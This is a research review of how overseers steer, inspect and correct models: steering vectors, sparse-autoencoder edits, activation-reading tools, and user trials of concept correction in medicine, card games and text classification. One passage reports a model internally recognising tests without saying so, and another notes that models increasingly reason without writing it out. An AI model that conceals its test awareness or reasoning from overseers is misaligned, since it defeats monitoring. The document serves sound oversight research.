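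The program has to read the activations at some point in the text, and earlier researchers had usually picked one of the formatting markers at the end of the prompt. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, reading at the marker that opens the label for the model's turn made 74.5% of the fears steerable, while reading at the neighbouring marker that closes the label made only 10.3% steerable. For moods, the closing marker did better, with 99.0% steerable compared with 72.5% for the opening one.

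Davarmanesh and colleagues automated the choice by measuring how much attention the model paid to the instruction at each point. They used the same measure to weight the training examples and select which layers to steer. Success rose to about 95%, from less than 50% for earlier methods, even though the descriptions of the concepts were no better. An overseer who had tried the closing marker on a fear would probably have concluded that the model couldn't be steered that way, however much she knew about fears.

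Robertson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the layer and the strength. Many researchers use the same layer for every concept, but the best layer varies by concept, so a concept can look impossible to steer when the settings are wrong for it. Testing a setting is slow because the model has to generate a new batch of answers for a judge to score. An automated search took 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found.

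They reduced this to 8.2 trials by searching only the 15 layers where the 500 difference vectors were most closely aligned. Before any steering, the program measured alignment at every layer as the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The shortcut made steering noticeably worse in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

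Some concepts remain hard to steer even with a good search. Robertson and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to what they call granularity, which has nothing to do with SteerEval's levels of detail. It is the ratio

𝒢 = γ / 𝒜,

where γ is the agreement between difference vectors for the same question and 𝒜 is the agreement between all of them. If γ is 0.6 and 𝒜 is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, and the concept points in nearly the same direction whatever the question. If γ is 0.6 but 𝒜 is only 0.2, the ratio is 3. The five pairs of instructions then agree on a direction for each question, but that direction changes from one question to the next, and their average is a poor compromise.

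Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and to need more trials (0.44). Both correlations are moderate, and granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in best scores. The measure is still useful for diagnosis. If γ is low, the instructions are inconsistent even on a single question, and rewriting them may help. If γ is high and 𝒜 is low, better wording probably won't help much, and the overseer may need a method that adapts the vector to each question. Telling these cases apart requires model expertise, or a program that supplies it, but no domain expertise.

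### What the overseer still has to judge

Programs can now write the contrasting instructions, find the direction and search for good settings, but they don't check whether the overseer has described the right concept. Robertson and colleagues used each definition to generate the instructions, the questions and the judge's scoring guide, so an error in the definition would carry through to all three. Suppose an overseer defines politeness as saying "please" and "thank you" often. Steering would add those words, and the judge could give full marks to a condescending answer that contained them.

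An answer with poor content may also score highly, because the judge rates how strongly the concept appears and how coherent the text is. For example, one of the 20 concepts was "economic", which the researchers defined as viewing information through ideas such as supply and demand. A model could do this in every answer and still get the economics wrong.

None of these studies compared a lay description with an expert's, so they can't show how much domain expertise would improve a vector. Expertise probably matters little for cooking metaphors or apathy, which most people understand. It could matter a lot for "clinical caution". A lay description might produce a model that adds warnings to everything, whereas a doctor might want one that is firm about dangerous symptoms and relaxed about harmless ones.

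Choosing the steering strength also takes some judgement. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made answers follow instructions less well with every method. In SteerEval, moderate strengths usually gave the best overall scores. A program can find the best setting only after someone has decided how much quality to give up for more of the concept. Both benchmarks give equal weight to the concept, the instruction and fluency, but a hospital that wants a friendlier chatbot might accept no loss of accuracy.

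Side effects can be harder to notice, especially when an overseer relies on a feature's label. A label can correctly describe when a feature is active without covering everything that changing it would do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma that was correctly labelled as active when the model disclaimed having human feelings or compared itself with humans. An overseer who found these disclaimers tiresome might reasonably turn the feature down. Doing so reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, but it also raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, while the answers remained fluent.

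A label based on the passages that activate a feature isn't enough to tell what the feature causes, so someone has to steer the feature and read the results. They need to test more than one strength, because the effect can change with strength. When the researchers turned up a similar disclaimer feature on Qwen3, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher instead. It is unclear how often this happens. A check of the 50 top-ranked features on Qwen3 found no other switch of this kind in which the text stayed fluent, but many of the stronger edits in that check had already degraded the text.

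The usual automatic checks, which look for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, missed much of this damage. They flagged none of the 96 answers in which Qwen3 took on the philosophical voice. Only 12 of those answers passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 before steering.

Edits that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Qwen3 had three features associated with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one of them left recipes and car instructions intact, but turning down all three to the same degree filled some answers with meaningless codes. One tomato soup recipe gave its ingredients as "Vc. 100+". The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions. An overseer who tested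 the edit only on philosophical questions would probably have missed the damage.

Noticing such effects takes little domain expertise, since anyone can see that the soup recipe is broken. But the overseer needs to know that an edit can affect unrelated tasks, and that passing an automatic check is weak evidence that the edit did no harm. In a medical model, where a damaged answer might still sound plausible, she would also need someone who could recognise the error. These tests used programs and prepared prompts, so they don't show how often people using a steering interface would catch such problems.

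### Reading activations as text

A newer kind of tool describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, which could spare an overseer the search through thousands of labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, built at Anthropic from two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

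The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. An overseer can read the tool's descriptions without training in neural networks or having thought of the concept beforehand. This is an advantage over steering vectors, which require her to name a concept first.

Readable descriptions aren't necessarily true. Training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative during training. The researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Such confirmation takes considerable expertise with models, so a lay overseer could understand a description but would have difficulty checking it.

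In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explained why Anthropic is putting more effort into inspecting activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

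## Trials in which experts and lay people correct a model's concepts

People who correct a model's concepts have gained much less than the simulations suggest. In the most direct trial, dermatologists and lay people often made the concepts more accurate, but neither group's decisions clearly improved. Less experienced doctors did improve in two other trials, but they also saw the model's findings, so the gains may have had little to do with correcting its concepts.

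### Doctors with skin images, lay people with cards

Furby and colleagues ran two trials. In the first, twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion. It predicted 22 clinical terms and used them to decide whether the growth was malignant. The model was right on 88% of its test images but on only seven of the ten in the trial.

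In the second trial, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. A blackjack player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. From the second game on, a model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Its concepts were the total of the player's cards, whether the player held an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had more than one card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

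Half the players had an accurate model, which got 99.8% of the concepts and 98.9% of the moves right. The others had an impaired model, which was trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. It got 96.4% of the concepts right but only 81.3% of the moves. For example, if a player holds a ten and a seven and the model misreads the seven as a two, it may suggest taking another card when the player should stop. A player who corrects the total to 17 can fix the suggestion without knowing any strategy.

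The screen showed the image, the model's answer and a scrolling list of concepts. Each concept had a slider from 0 for "absent" to 1 for "present", and moving it updated the model's answer at once. The participants then gave their own answer. All twelve doctors had sliders, and one of their two groups also saw heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the model. The blackjack players formed eight groups, four for each model. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concepts, a third had sliders as well, and the fourth had sliders and heat maps.

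### Corrections and experiments

Many people never used the sliders. Seven of the twelve doctors used them, making 93 changes on about 32 of the group's 120 judgements. Of the 52 lay people who had sliders, 23 used them, making 243 changes on about 60 moves in 728 games.

Two doctors made almost 60 of the 93 changes, so the expert results depend heavily on them. Both agreed that they could diagnose skin disease from images, while most of the other doctors strongly agreed. Confidence made little difference to whether a doctor intervened at all. Four of the seven more confident doctors made at least one change, as did three of the five less confident ones.

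Furby and colleagues classed a change as an error correction if the person altered the concept only once on that case and left it close to 0 or 1. They called every other change a "feature adjustment", which usually meant the person was probing the model. For example, a doctor might raise "plaque" to 0.6, see whether the diagnosis changes, and then restore the original value.

| Participants | Error corrections | Feature adjustments |
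|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 48 | 45 |
| Lay people, accurate model | 11 | 73 |
| Lay people, impaired model | 72 | 87 |

This division is based on how a slider moved, not on the person's intent or accuracy, so it counts a confident mistake as an error correction and leaves out a correct but hesitant 0.8. Still, it is reassuring that players made far more apparent corrections with the blackjack model that had more to correct. They also used the sliders less over time, except on hands where the model had misread a concept. On those hands they kept making about two changes. Lay people could evidently find the model's mistakes when the right answer was visible on the table.

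### Better concepts without better diagnoses

The doctors' changes usually improved or maintained the concepts' accuracy, measured against dermatologists' labels for the images. The model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve, and they tended to get worse as the number of changes grew. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues concluded that the model relied on different concepts from the ones the doctors chose to adjust. This is the problem of a concept having a correct value that *f*, the part of the model that turns concepts into answers, doesn't use well. But the result is a harsh test of the doctors' corrections because it includes their experiments. Setting a concept to a false value to see what happens will naturally make the model's answer worse for a moment.

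On the blackjack table, corrections raised the impaired model's accuracy or left it unchanged, but lowered the accurate model's. The break-even rule predicts this pattern. The accurate model misjudged about 2 concepts in every 1,000, so almost any lasting change would introduce a mistake. The impaired model misjudged about 36 in every 1,000, and a person who can read a playing card makes fewer mistakes than that. However, few people made more than three changes on a hand, so the steepest declines are based on very little data.

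### What the participants decided

The decision a person makes after seeing a model's revised answer matters more than the answer itself. The doctors who used the sliders were right on 78.6% of the images, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. If the sliders had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 46% of the time (p = 0.46), and researchers usually want less than 5%.

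The lay people who used the sliders chose the recommended move 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for everyone else. One table in the paper swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the overall average of 83.6%. The gain was not significant compared with the groups that had no sliders (p = 0.27) or with people who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195). The next table shows the share of recommended moves in each group.

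| What the players had | Accurate model | Impaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| All of these and heat maps, sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| All of these and heat maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players did best with the accurate model when they could see its concepts but not change them. Showing the concepts was the only feature that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.042). However, Furby and colleagues report ten such tests, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.

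With the impaired model, players who used the sliders did better than players who ignored them. Because players chose whether to intervene, the difference may be due to the interventions, or those who intervened may have already been more attentive or better at blackjack.

The same problem affects the results on agreement. Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they left the sliders alone, but only 65.6% of the time when they used them. Furby and colleagues think intervening gave the doctors a more realistic level of trust, since the model was right on 70% of the images. But a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to use the sliders. A realistic rate of agreement is also useful only if the doctor agrees with the model in the cases where it is correct.

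Lay people who intervened seemed to agree with the model more often, 86.7% of the time compared with 77.1%. But this counts agreement with any suggestion the model made during a move, and each change to a slider could produce a new one. If only the original suggestion counts, the rates are almost the same, 76.7% and 77.1%. Agreement with the model's last suggestion was 83.3%. Some players may have changed the model's suggestion to match their own view, while others may have followed its new suggestion, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

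Furby and colleagues suspect that lay people follow a model when they are unsure, which would be dangerous wherever the users aren't experts. To gauge trust, they compare how often players agreed with each model to how accurate it was, but they mistakenly quote the models' accuracy on concepts (99.8% and 96.4%) instead of on moves (98.9% and 81.3%). Players agreed with the impaired model 74.6% of the time, which is 22 points below its accuracy on concepts but only 7 below its accuracy on moves, so they distrusted it much less than the paper implies.

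### Two tasks instead of two levels of expertise

The doctors and the card players did different tasks, so the two trials are not a direct comparison of experts with lay people. The blackjack players corrected concepts that take no training to recognize, such as whether a card is a seven. They were as good at this as any professional, and lacked expertise only in choosing a move. The doctors corrected clinical terms on single photographs, without the patient's history or the high-quality images they might have in a clinic.

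The lay trial is therefore good evidence that people without training can repair concepts they can plainly see, but it offers no evidence about whether they can correct "streaks" or "plaque". To test that, researchers would have to give lay people and dermatologists the same skin images and randomly assign who can use the sliders. They would also need far more than twelve doctors and ten images, since with ten images, a single image changes a doctor's score by ten percentage points.

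### Editing a profile of one's own interests

Editing concepts worked much better in an earlier trial that Furby and colleagues review. Twenty computer science researchers used a system that recommends papers. It summarised each person's interests as a list of short phrases drawn from 20 to 25 papers related to their work. The participants first edited this list, deleting about five phrases and adding about one on average. They then looked through the recommendations, saved the papers they wanted to read, and adjusted later recommendations, mostly by marking phrases to favour or avoid.

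The adjustments improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%, depending on the measure. Scores on these measures are higher when the papers a person saves appear near the top of the recommendations, and the largest gain was in the top five. The first recommendations already used the tidied list, so the improvement came from people saying what they wanted next, not from removing the system's mistakes.

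A researcher is the best authority on what she wants to read, so there is barely any gap between lay and expert judgement here. The concepts also may not have been essential. The same people used another system that had no concepts and only let them exclude some of the starting papers. Its recommendations improved by 18% to 40%, and the two systems' gains did not differ significantly.

Editing someone else's profile is harder than editing one's own. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two annotators trained in computer science edited other people's interest profiles for 45 search queries, and the search results improved. This suggests that domain expertise can partly replace knowledge of the user, although two annotators are too few to show how much expertise the task requires.

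*CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that lets people edit a written list of their interests and gives those edits lasting priority over what it infers. Its randomized tests examine how well the system delivers content for an interest that someone has added. Editing can't be useful without this, but the tests don't show whether people are later glad of the edits they choose.

### Choosing concepts and directing attention

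People who understand a subject well enough to describe it may still not know what would help a model. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) showed 30 crowd workers 30 bird photographs each. For each photograph, the workers chose the concepts they considered relevant to the species from a list of 28, such as wing colour and bill shape. A model then identified the bird using only its own predictions for the chosen concepts.

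The model had to cope with any selection without retraining. If *c* is the list of predicted concepts and *m* is a list with 1 for each chosen concept and 0 for each of the rest, the model received

(*c* × *m*, *m*),

where each concept is multiplied by its own entry in *m*. The multiplication sets unchosen concepts to 0. The second copy of *m* is there so that the model can tell "nobody chose this" from "the bird doesn't have this".

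A program also selected concepts, starting with all 28 and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal left the model's prediction of the species most certain. With six concepts chosen this way, the model identified 76.1% of birds, about as many as with all 28. The model did worse with the workers' choices than with the same number of concepts picked at random, however many the workers chose.

The workers favoured familiar features such as shape and bill length. They seldom chose the colour of the nape or under the tail, and some said they found such terms hard to understand. Inexperience is a real disadvantage here, but a smaller one than results on CUB suggest. CUB's processed labels are the same for every bird of a species, so the model can learn to predict an obscure colour from the rest of the bird, and the prediction then helps to identify the species, which a person looking at one photograph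 has no reason to expect.

Barker and colleagues acknowledge that experts might choose differently. But even an ornithologist could choose badly by picking a feature the model can't detect, as with the robots' knees. The results also don't show that lay people would correct values badly, since the workers only picked concepts and never saw or changed the model's predictions. The workers also disagreed a great deal with one another. When several saw the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average.

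Knowledge of models isn't enough on its own. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, recruited 18 people who knew machine learning, mostly master's and PhD students. The participants worked with a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with similar parts of its training images. In one version, they could choose which squares of a 7 × 7 grid the model should use and then see its new answer. In the other, they saw only a fixed explanation. They had to accept or reject the model's original answer, which was wrong half the time.

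Over 1,400 decisions, participants were right 73.6% of the time with the grid and 72.7% without it, a difference that was not significant. They were much better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones. Even when their choices led the model from the wrong species to the right one, participants rejected the original answer only 65.4% of the time and endorsed it in the remaining third of cases.

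Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how much the participants knew about birds, but a birder would probably have recognised the better answer more often. The effect may also have been small because most of the birds were large and centred in the picture, so the model rarely needed help finding them. The participants chose parts of an image rather than editing named concepts, so the study is only indirect evidence about concept corrections.

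### Medical corrections without clinicians

Medical papers still often test corrections by simulation, sometimes under names that suggest a person made them. In the "Clinician Intervention" experiment in *NeRD* (2026), a program corrected the concepts for dermoscopy images by copying recorded values. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections on each of 73 images. The program intervened only on images where both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. A clinician wouldn't have known which images those were, and might have spent time on others or made some correct diagnoses wrong.

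*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) is more explicit about this limit, describing its test as an idealised one that assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. Supplying correct concept values improved diagnosis by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a clinician who made no mistakes would therefore have improved the diagnosis of masses very little.

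*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) tested both correct and incorrect changes to a model's concepts. Correcting 18 concepts raised accuracy by 8.8 points to 82.8%, while entering wrong values made the diagnoses worse in proportion to their number. An overseer's accuracy therefore matters with such a model, because her mistakes affect the diagnoses as well as her corrections do.

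### Trainees and specialists with the same model

Two trials with clinicians come closer to isolating the effect of expertise, because doctors with different amounts of experience used the same model on the same kind of case. In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias using Multimodal Data*, Wu, Liu and colleagues studied three rare tumours at the back of the eye. Six doctors training in ophthalmology and two senior specialists first diagnosed patients without help. Two months later, they did so again with the model, which showed its ten highest-scoring concepts and let them adjust the scores.

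| Doctors | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model | F1 alone | F1 with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six trainees | 51.9% | 65.5% | 38.5% | 54.7% |
| Two senior specialists | 91.4% | 91.4% | 84.6% | 85.7% |

The F1 score, which balances missed tumours against false alarms, is the better measure here because 39 of the 58 patients in the model's test set had melanoma. If the doctors judged those patients, a doctor who always answered "melanoma" would have been right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the trainees were with the model's help.

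The trainees clearly gained more than the specialists, but the specialists had little room to improve. The trial doesn't show that the trainees corrected anything well. They first saw the model's concepts in the same session in which they could adjust them, so the benefit may have come from reading a list of relevant signs. Wu and colleagues stress the model's value for teaching. The trainees remained far less accurate than the model, whose F1 score was 91.0%, perhaps because they didn't yet know what the listed signs implied.

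The same project offers some evidence on who should write the concepts. The language model GPT-4 extracted them from the medical reports of 97 patients, and two senior ophthalmologists then removed five and added twelve. Their changes made little difference. On average, 54% of the top ten concepts the project's model gave for a patient matched specialists' annotations with the revised list, compared with 53% with the original. But the original list already contained specialist knowledge, because eye doctors at a hospital wrote the reports.

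Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, gave clinicians a larger role. Four junior radiologists, with one to five years' experience, and four senior ones judged 300 breast lesions. After a break of more than two weeks, they saw the cases again and used standard terms to describe features of each lesion, such as its shape and whether its margin was distinct. The model combined each description with the images and returned a probability of cancer, three likely risk grades and a heat map. The radiologist then made a final judgement.

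The readers detected 67.9% of cancers without the model and 74.0% with it, without raising more false alarms. The two weakest junior readers improved most, from 56.4% to 71.8% and from 57.7% to 70.5%. With the model's help, junior readers moved cancers to a higher risk grade 91 times and senior readers did so 60 times, so senior readers also benefited, but less.

In this design, the overseer supplies the concepts instead of correcting the model's, and a single concept can greatly change its prediction. For one cancer, leaving out the word "indistinct", which described the margin, lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.744. A junior radiologist who misjudged that margin could have led the model to rate the cancer as probably benign. Yet the juniors' descriptions were evidently good enough for the model to help them on average.

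It is harder to tell how much their descriptions contributed, because every reader worked alone first and with the model second, and the model's help combined the effect of the reader's own words with a probability, suggested grades and a heat map. A group that received model output based on a specialist's descriptions would have shown how much the juniors' mistakes worsened their results. Even the juniors were qualified to use the standard terms, so the trial provides little evidence about how a patient or a general nurse would do.

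## User studies of tools for explaining and editing models

Some tools let an overseer edit a whole model instead of correcting one case at a time. In several studies, people without special training improved a model by removing features plainly irrelevant to its task. They did less well when a single feature mixed relevant and irrelevant information. Researchers know much less about how people cope with faults they have no reason to suspect.

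### Removing concepts from an image model

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, added concepts to ordinary image networks that were already trained. Their method represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal values, which a program can calculate from example images or from the concept's name. The model measures how strongly an image shows each concept (*c*) and combines these values using a separate set of weights (*w*) for each category:

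score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*.

An overseer removes a concept from a category by setting the concept's weight for that category to zero. This changes how the model classifies all future images, without retraining.

To test such edits, the researchers planted faults using MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else appears in them. In one case, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but no test photograph did. A model trained this way can treat signs of a cat as evidence of a keyboard. Suppose "keys" has a weight of 2 and "whiskers" 1.5, and a concept counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent. A keyboard with no cat scores only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model may choose "computer" instead. Removing "whiskers" from the model raises the keyboard's score to 2.

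Thirty volunteers worked through nine of these cases. For each one, the screen showed the category to fix and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it, and the volunteers chose which concepts to remove. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine cases, so they couldn't use trial and error.

The volunteers removed an average of 3.65 concepts per case and took an average of 34 seconds per case, or about five minutes each for all nine cases. Accuracy on the affected categories rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of listed concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from the volunteers' choices. Every volunteer improved the model on average, though only eight improved it in all nine cases.

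The researchers compared these edits with two methods that had access to photographs like those in the test. A "greedy" program removed as many concepts as the volunteer had, each time picking the one whose removal raised accuracy most. Fine-tuning trained the model further on photographs without the misleading object. The volunteers' edits achieved just over 80% of the greedy program's accuracy gain and almost half of fine-tuning's.

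| Category (what the training photographs also showed) | Before | Volunteers | Greedy program | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard (cat) | 52.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Car (snow) | 62.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Bed (cat) | 70.0% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Bed (dog) | 72.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Pillow (clock) | 74.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Couch (cat) | 68.0% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
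| Fork (tomato) | 60.0% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 96.0% |
| Television (fireplace) | 42.0% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Painting (lamp) | 58.0% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |

The volunteers barely improved the models for forks, televisions and paintings, but the greedy program did only slightly better, so removing listed concepts probably couldn't have repaired those models much, whoever chose the concepts. Better choices would have made a large difference only for couches. In three cases the volunteers beat the greedy program, which can miss a good combination because it picks one concept at a time.

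Each model sorted photographs into five categories, and these figures cover only the affected one. Each category had about 50 test photographs, so the gain for paintings amounts to little more than one photograph.

### Why ordinary knowledge was enough

The study was aimed at machine-learning practitioners and researchers, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected no information about the participants, so the results can't show whether experience helped. Experience was unlikely to help much because the task was simple. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already found the faulty category and ranked its concepts, and the volunteers only had to keep or remove each concept, with no numbers to set. The instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the category, and people don't need machine-learning experience to know that whiskers are not part of a keyboard.

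In a second test, a technical decision improved accuracy more than recognising the irrelevant object did. The researchers took ten similar cases and removed the misleading concept themselves, which raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. When they also scaled up the category's remaining weights to restore the original total, accuracy reached 75.0%. In the keyboard example, removing "whiskers" reduces the total weight from 3.5 to 2, so the program would multiply the remaining weights by 1.75. A tool can rescale the weights automatically, but someone with model expertise has to build that step in.

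An overseer also needs to understand the model because some of the fault may lie outside the concepts. One version of the model has an extra component that uses the network's internal values directly to recover accuracy lost by relying only on concepts. The same edit with rescaling helped this version less, raising accuracy from 65.7% to 71.3%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to information about the misleading object that remains in the extra component. An overseer who looked only at the concepts would think she had removed that information.

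Overseers would need more domain expertise for specialised subjects. When the researchers applied their method to skin lesions, the model treated irregular streaks and atypical pigment networks as signs of malignancy, and regular streaks and typical networks as signs of a benign lesion. These weights agree with medical knowledge, but a lay overseer told to remove whatever seemed unrelated would have no good way to choose what to remove.

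### Teaching a program to sort messages

Seven years earlier, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar kind of editing on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each participant used an email-like program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible.

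The 37 people in the control group could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words had influenced each prediction, and could add words, remove them or drag a bar to change their importance. The program estimated how typical a word was of each topic as

(times seen in the topic + starting count) / (the same sum over all words).

The starting count is normally 1. Dragging up the hockey bar for "goalie" increased this count, as if the word had already appeared in more hockey messages. Participants could use the bar without knowing the formula behind it.

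People who could edit words labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the control group. They also added about 35 words and removed seven of the program's original ten. The table gives the average F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Words the program could use | Labelling only | Labelling and editing words |
|---|---|---|
| A short list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

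Participants worked with the short list, which contained ten automatically chosen words in the control group and each person's own selection in the other group. The second row comes from a later analysis, in which labelling alone gave the better result because the control group had labelled nearly four times as many messages. After an equal number of actions, labelling alone never did better. A rough description in words therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

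The group that could edit words also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made its predictions. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, because that group took it with a display of important words like the one they had just used, while the control group had no such display. Even so, the group that could edit words corrected the program successfully after a tutorial that didn't explain how it worked. People who could already tell hockey from baseball seem to have learned enough about the model from the interface to correct it. The study doesn't show how well they would have done with a subject they didn't know.

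### When a relevant feature carries a bias

The features of a neural network are harder to judge than single words because they have no names and may respond to several things at once. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with text classifiers with 30 learned features each. A program drew a word cloud for each feature, showing the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers judged which category each cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the model used a feature, the program switched that feature off and retrained the last part of the model.

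Using workers' answers to decide which features to switch off worked well when the faulty features were plainly irrelevant to the subject. One classifier for distinguishing Christian texts from atheist ones had learned to associate names such as Keith and Gregg with atheism. After about 14 of its 30 features were switched off, its F1 score fell slightly on messages from the original source, from 0.853 to 0.828, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere.

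Gender bias was harder to reduce. A second classifier labeled the subjects of short biographies as surgeons or nurses, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off about 11 features based on the workers' answers reduced the gender gap from 0.250 to 0.163 in one type of error and from 0.338 to 0.149 in the other. But the same procedure increased gender bias in classifiers that detect abusive language.

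The workers probably answered the question correctly. A phrase such as "his surgical expertise" does suggest a surgeon, and an insult aimed at girls is abusive. The instructions had warned the workers not to treat gender as evidence for either category. But each of these features responded to gender as well as to the relevant content, and the program could only keep a feature whole or switch it off. Asking more workers would have produced the same answer.

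The researchers then had one annotator switch off every feature whose main phrases mentioned gender, even if those phrases were also relevant. This reduced the bias further for surgeons and nurses. It also reduced three of the four measures of bias in the tests on abusive language, and left the fourth about the same. The classifiers became less accurate, by 4% on one set of abusive texts and 1% on another. To use the stricter rule, someone had to understand that a useful feature can also carry a bias and decide how much accuracy to give up, but they didn't need to know about surgery or online abuse.

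A correct judgement about a word can also have unpredictable effects. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) describes a point-and-click tool intended to be easy for non-experts. Users can tell a hate-speech detector to ignore words such as "muslims", which it has wrongly learned to treat as a sign of hate. Most people could make that judgement. The tests simulated the user with a list of group names, and the effect of the correction depended on which training examples the program applied it to.

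| Where the program applied the edit | First set of posts | Second set of posts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.2% | 64.5% |
| Examples the model had classified correctly | 90.1% | 62.3% |
| Examples the model had misclassified | 86.3% | 67.9% |

The edit helped on one set of posts and hurt on the other, and changing the examples reversed the pattern. A lay overseer would have no reason to expect this, and even a specialist would need to test both options. The experiments' only participants were two graduate students, who took about 60 seconds to give feedback on each text with the tool and 110 seconds without it.

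### Who gives the feedback

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to correct a language-processing model. Seven used selected participants, three used crowd workers, four simulated the feedback, and one didn't report who provided it. Only some of the selected participants knew about machine learning.

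Nearly all of these studies involved sorting texts into categories, partly because lay people can easily judge which words matter. The survey excludes a few such tasks, including spotting deceptive reviews, because lay people are generally bad at them. The field has therefore tended to test non-experts on tasks where they were most likely to succeed. In one study the survey covers, people based their feedback mainly on common sense and knowledge of English.

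The survey also reports that people consistently tend to correct only the few features that differ most from what they expected. Lay people in particular are poor at adjusting explanations by exact amounts. This favours tools that let users keep or remove a concept over those that require them to set a weight. The survey recommends relying on feedback from several people and letting them check it before it changes the model.

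In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to get feedback from their own team or domain experts, where possible, instead of end users. Their argument is mainly about trust, not the quality of end users' edits. Faulty models tend to give implausible explanations, and users who see them may lose confidence in the product. They still consider feedback from end users essential for some faults.

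### Faults that nobody suspects

The volunteers in the image study knew that something was wrong and which category it affected, but an overseer of a real model often knows neither. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted false clues. They then measured how well three kinds of explanation would reveal these clues to someone who didn't know what to look for. One kind scores the parts of an image by their influence on the model's answer, another measures the model's sensitivity to named concepts, and the third ranks training examples by their influence on the answer.

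All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user didn't know the clue in advance, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The first kind could also suggest that a model relied on a false clue when it did not. An overseer who trusted such an explanation might damage a sound model by trying to repair it.

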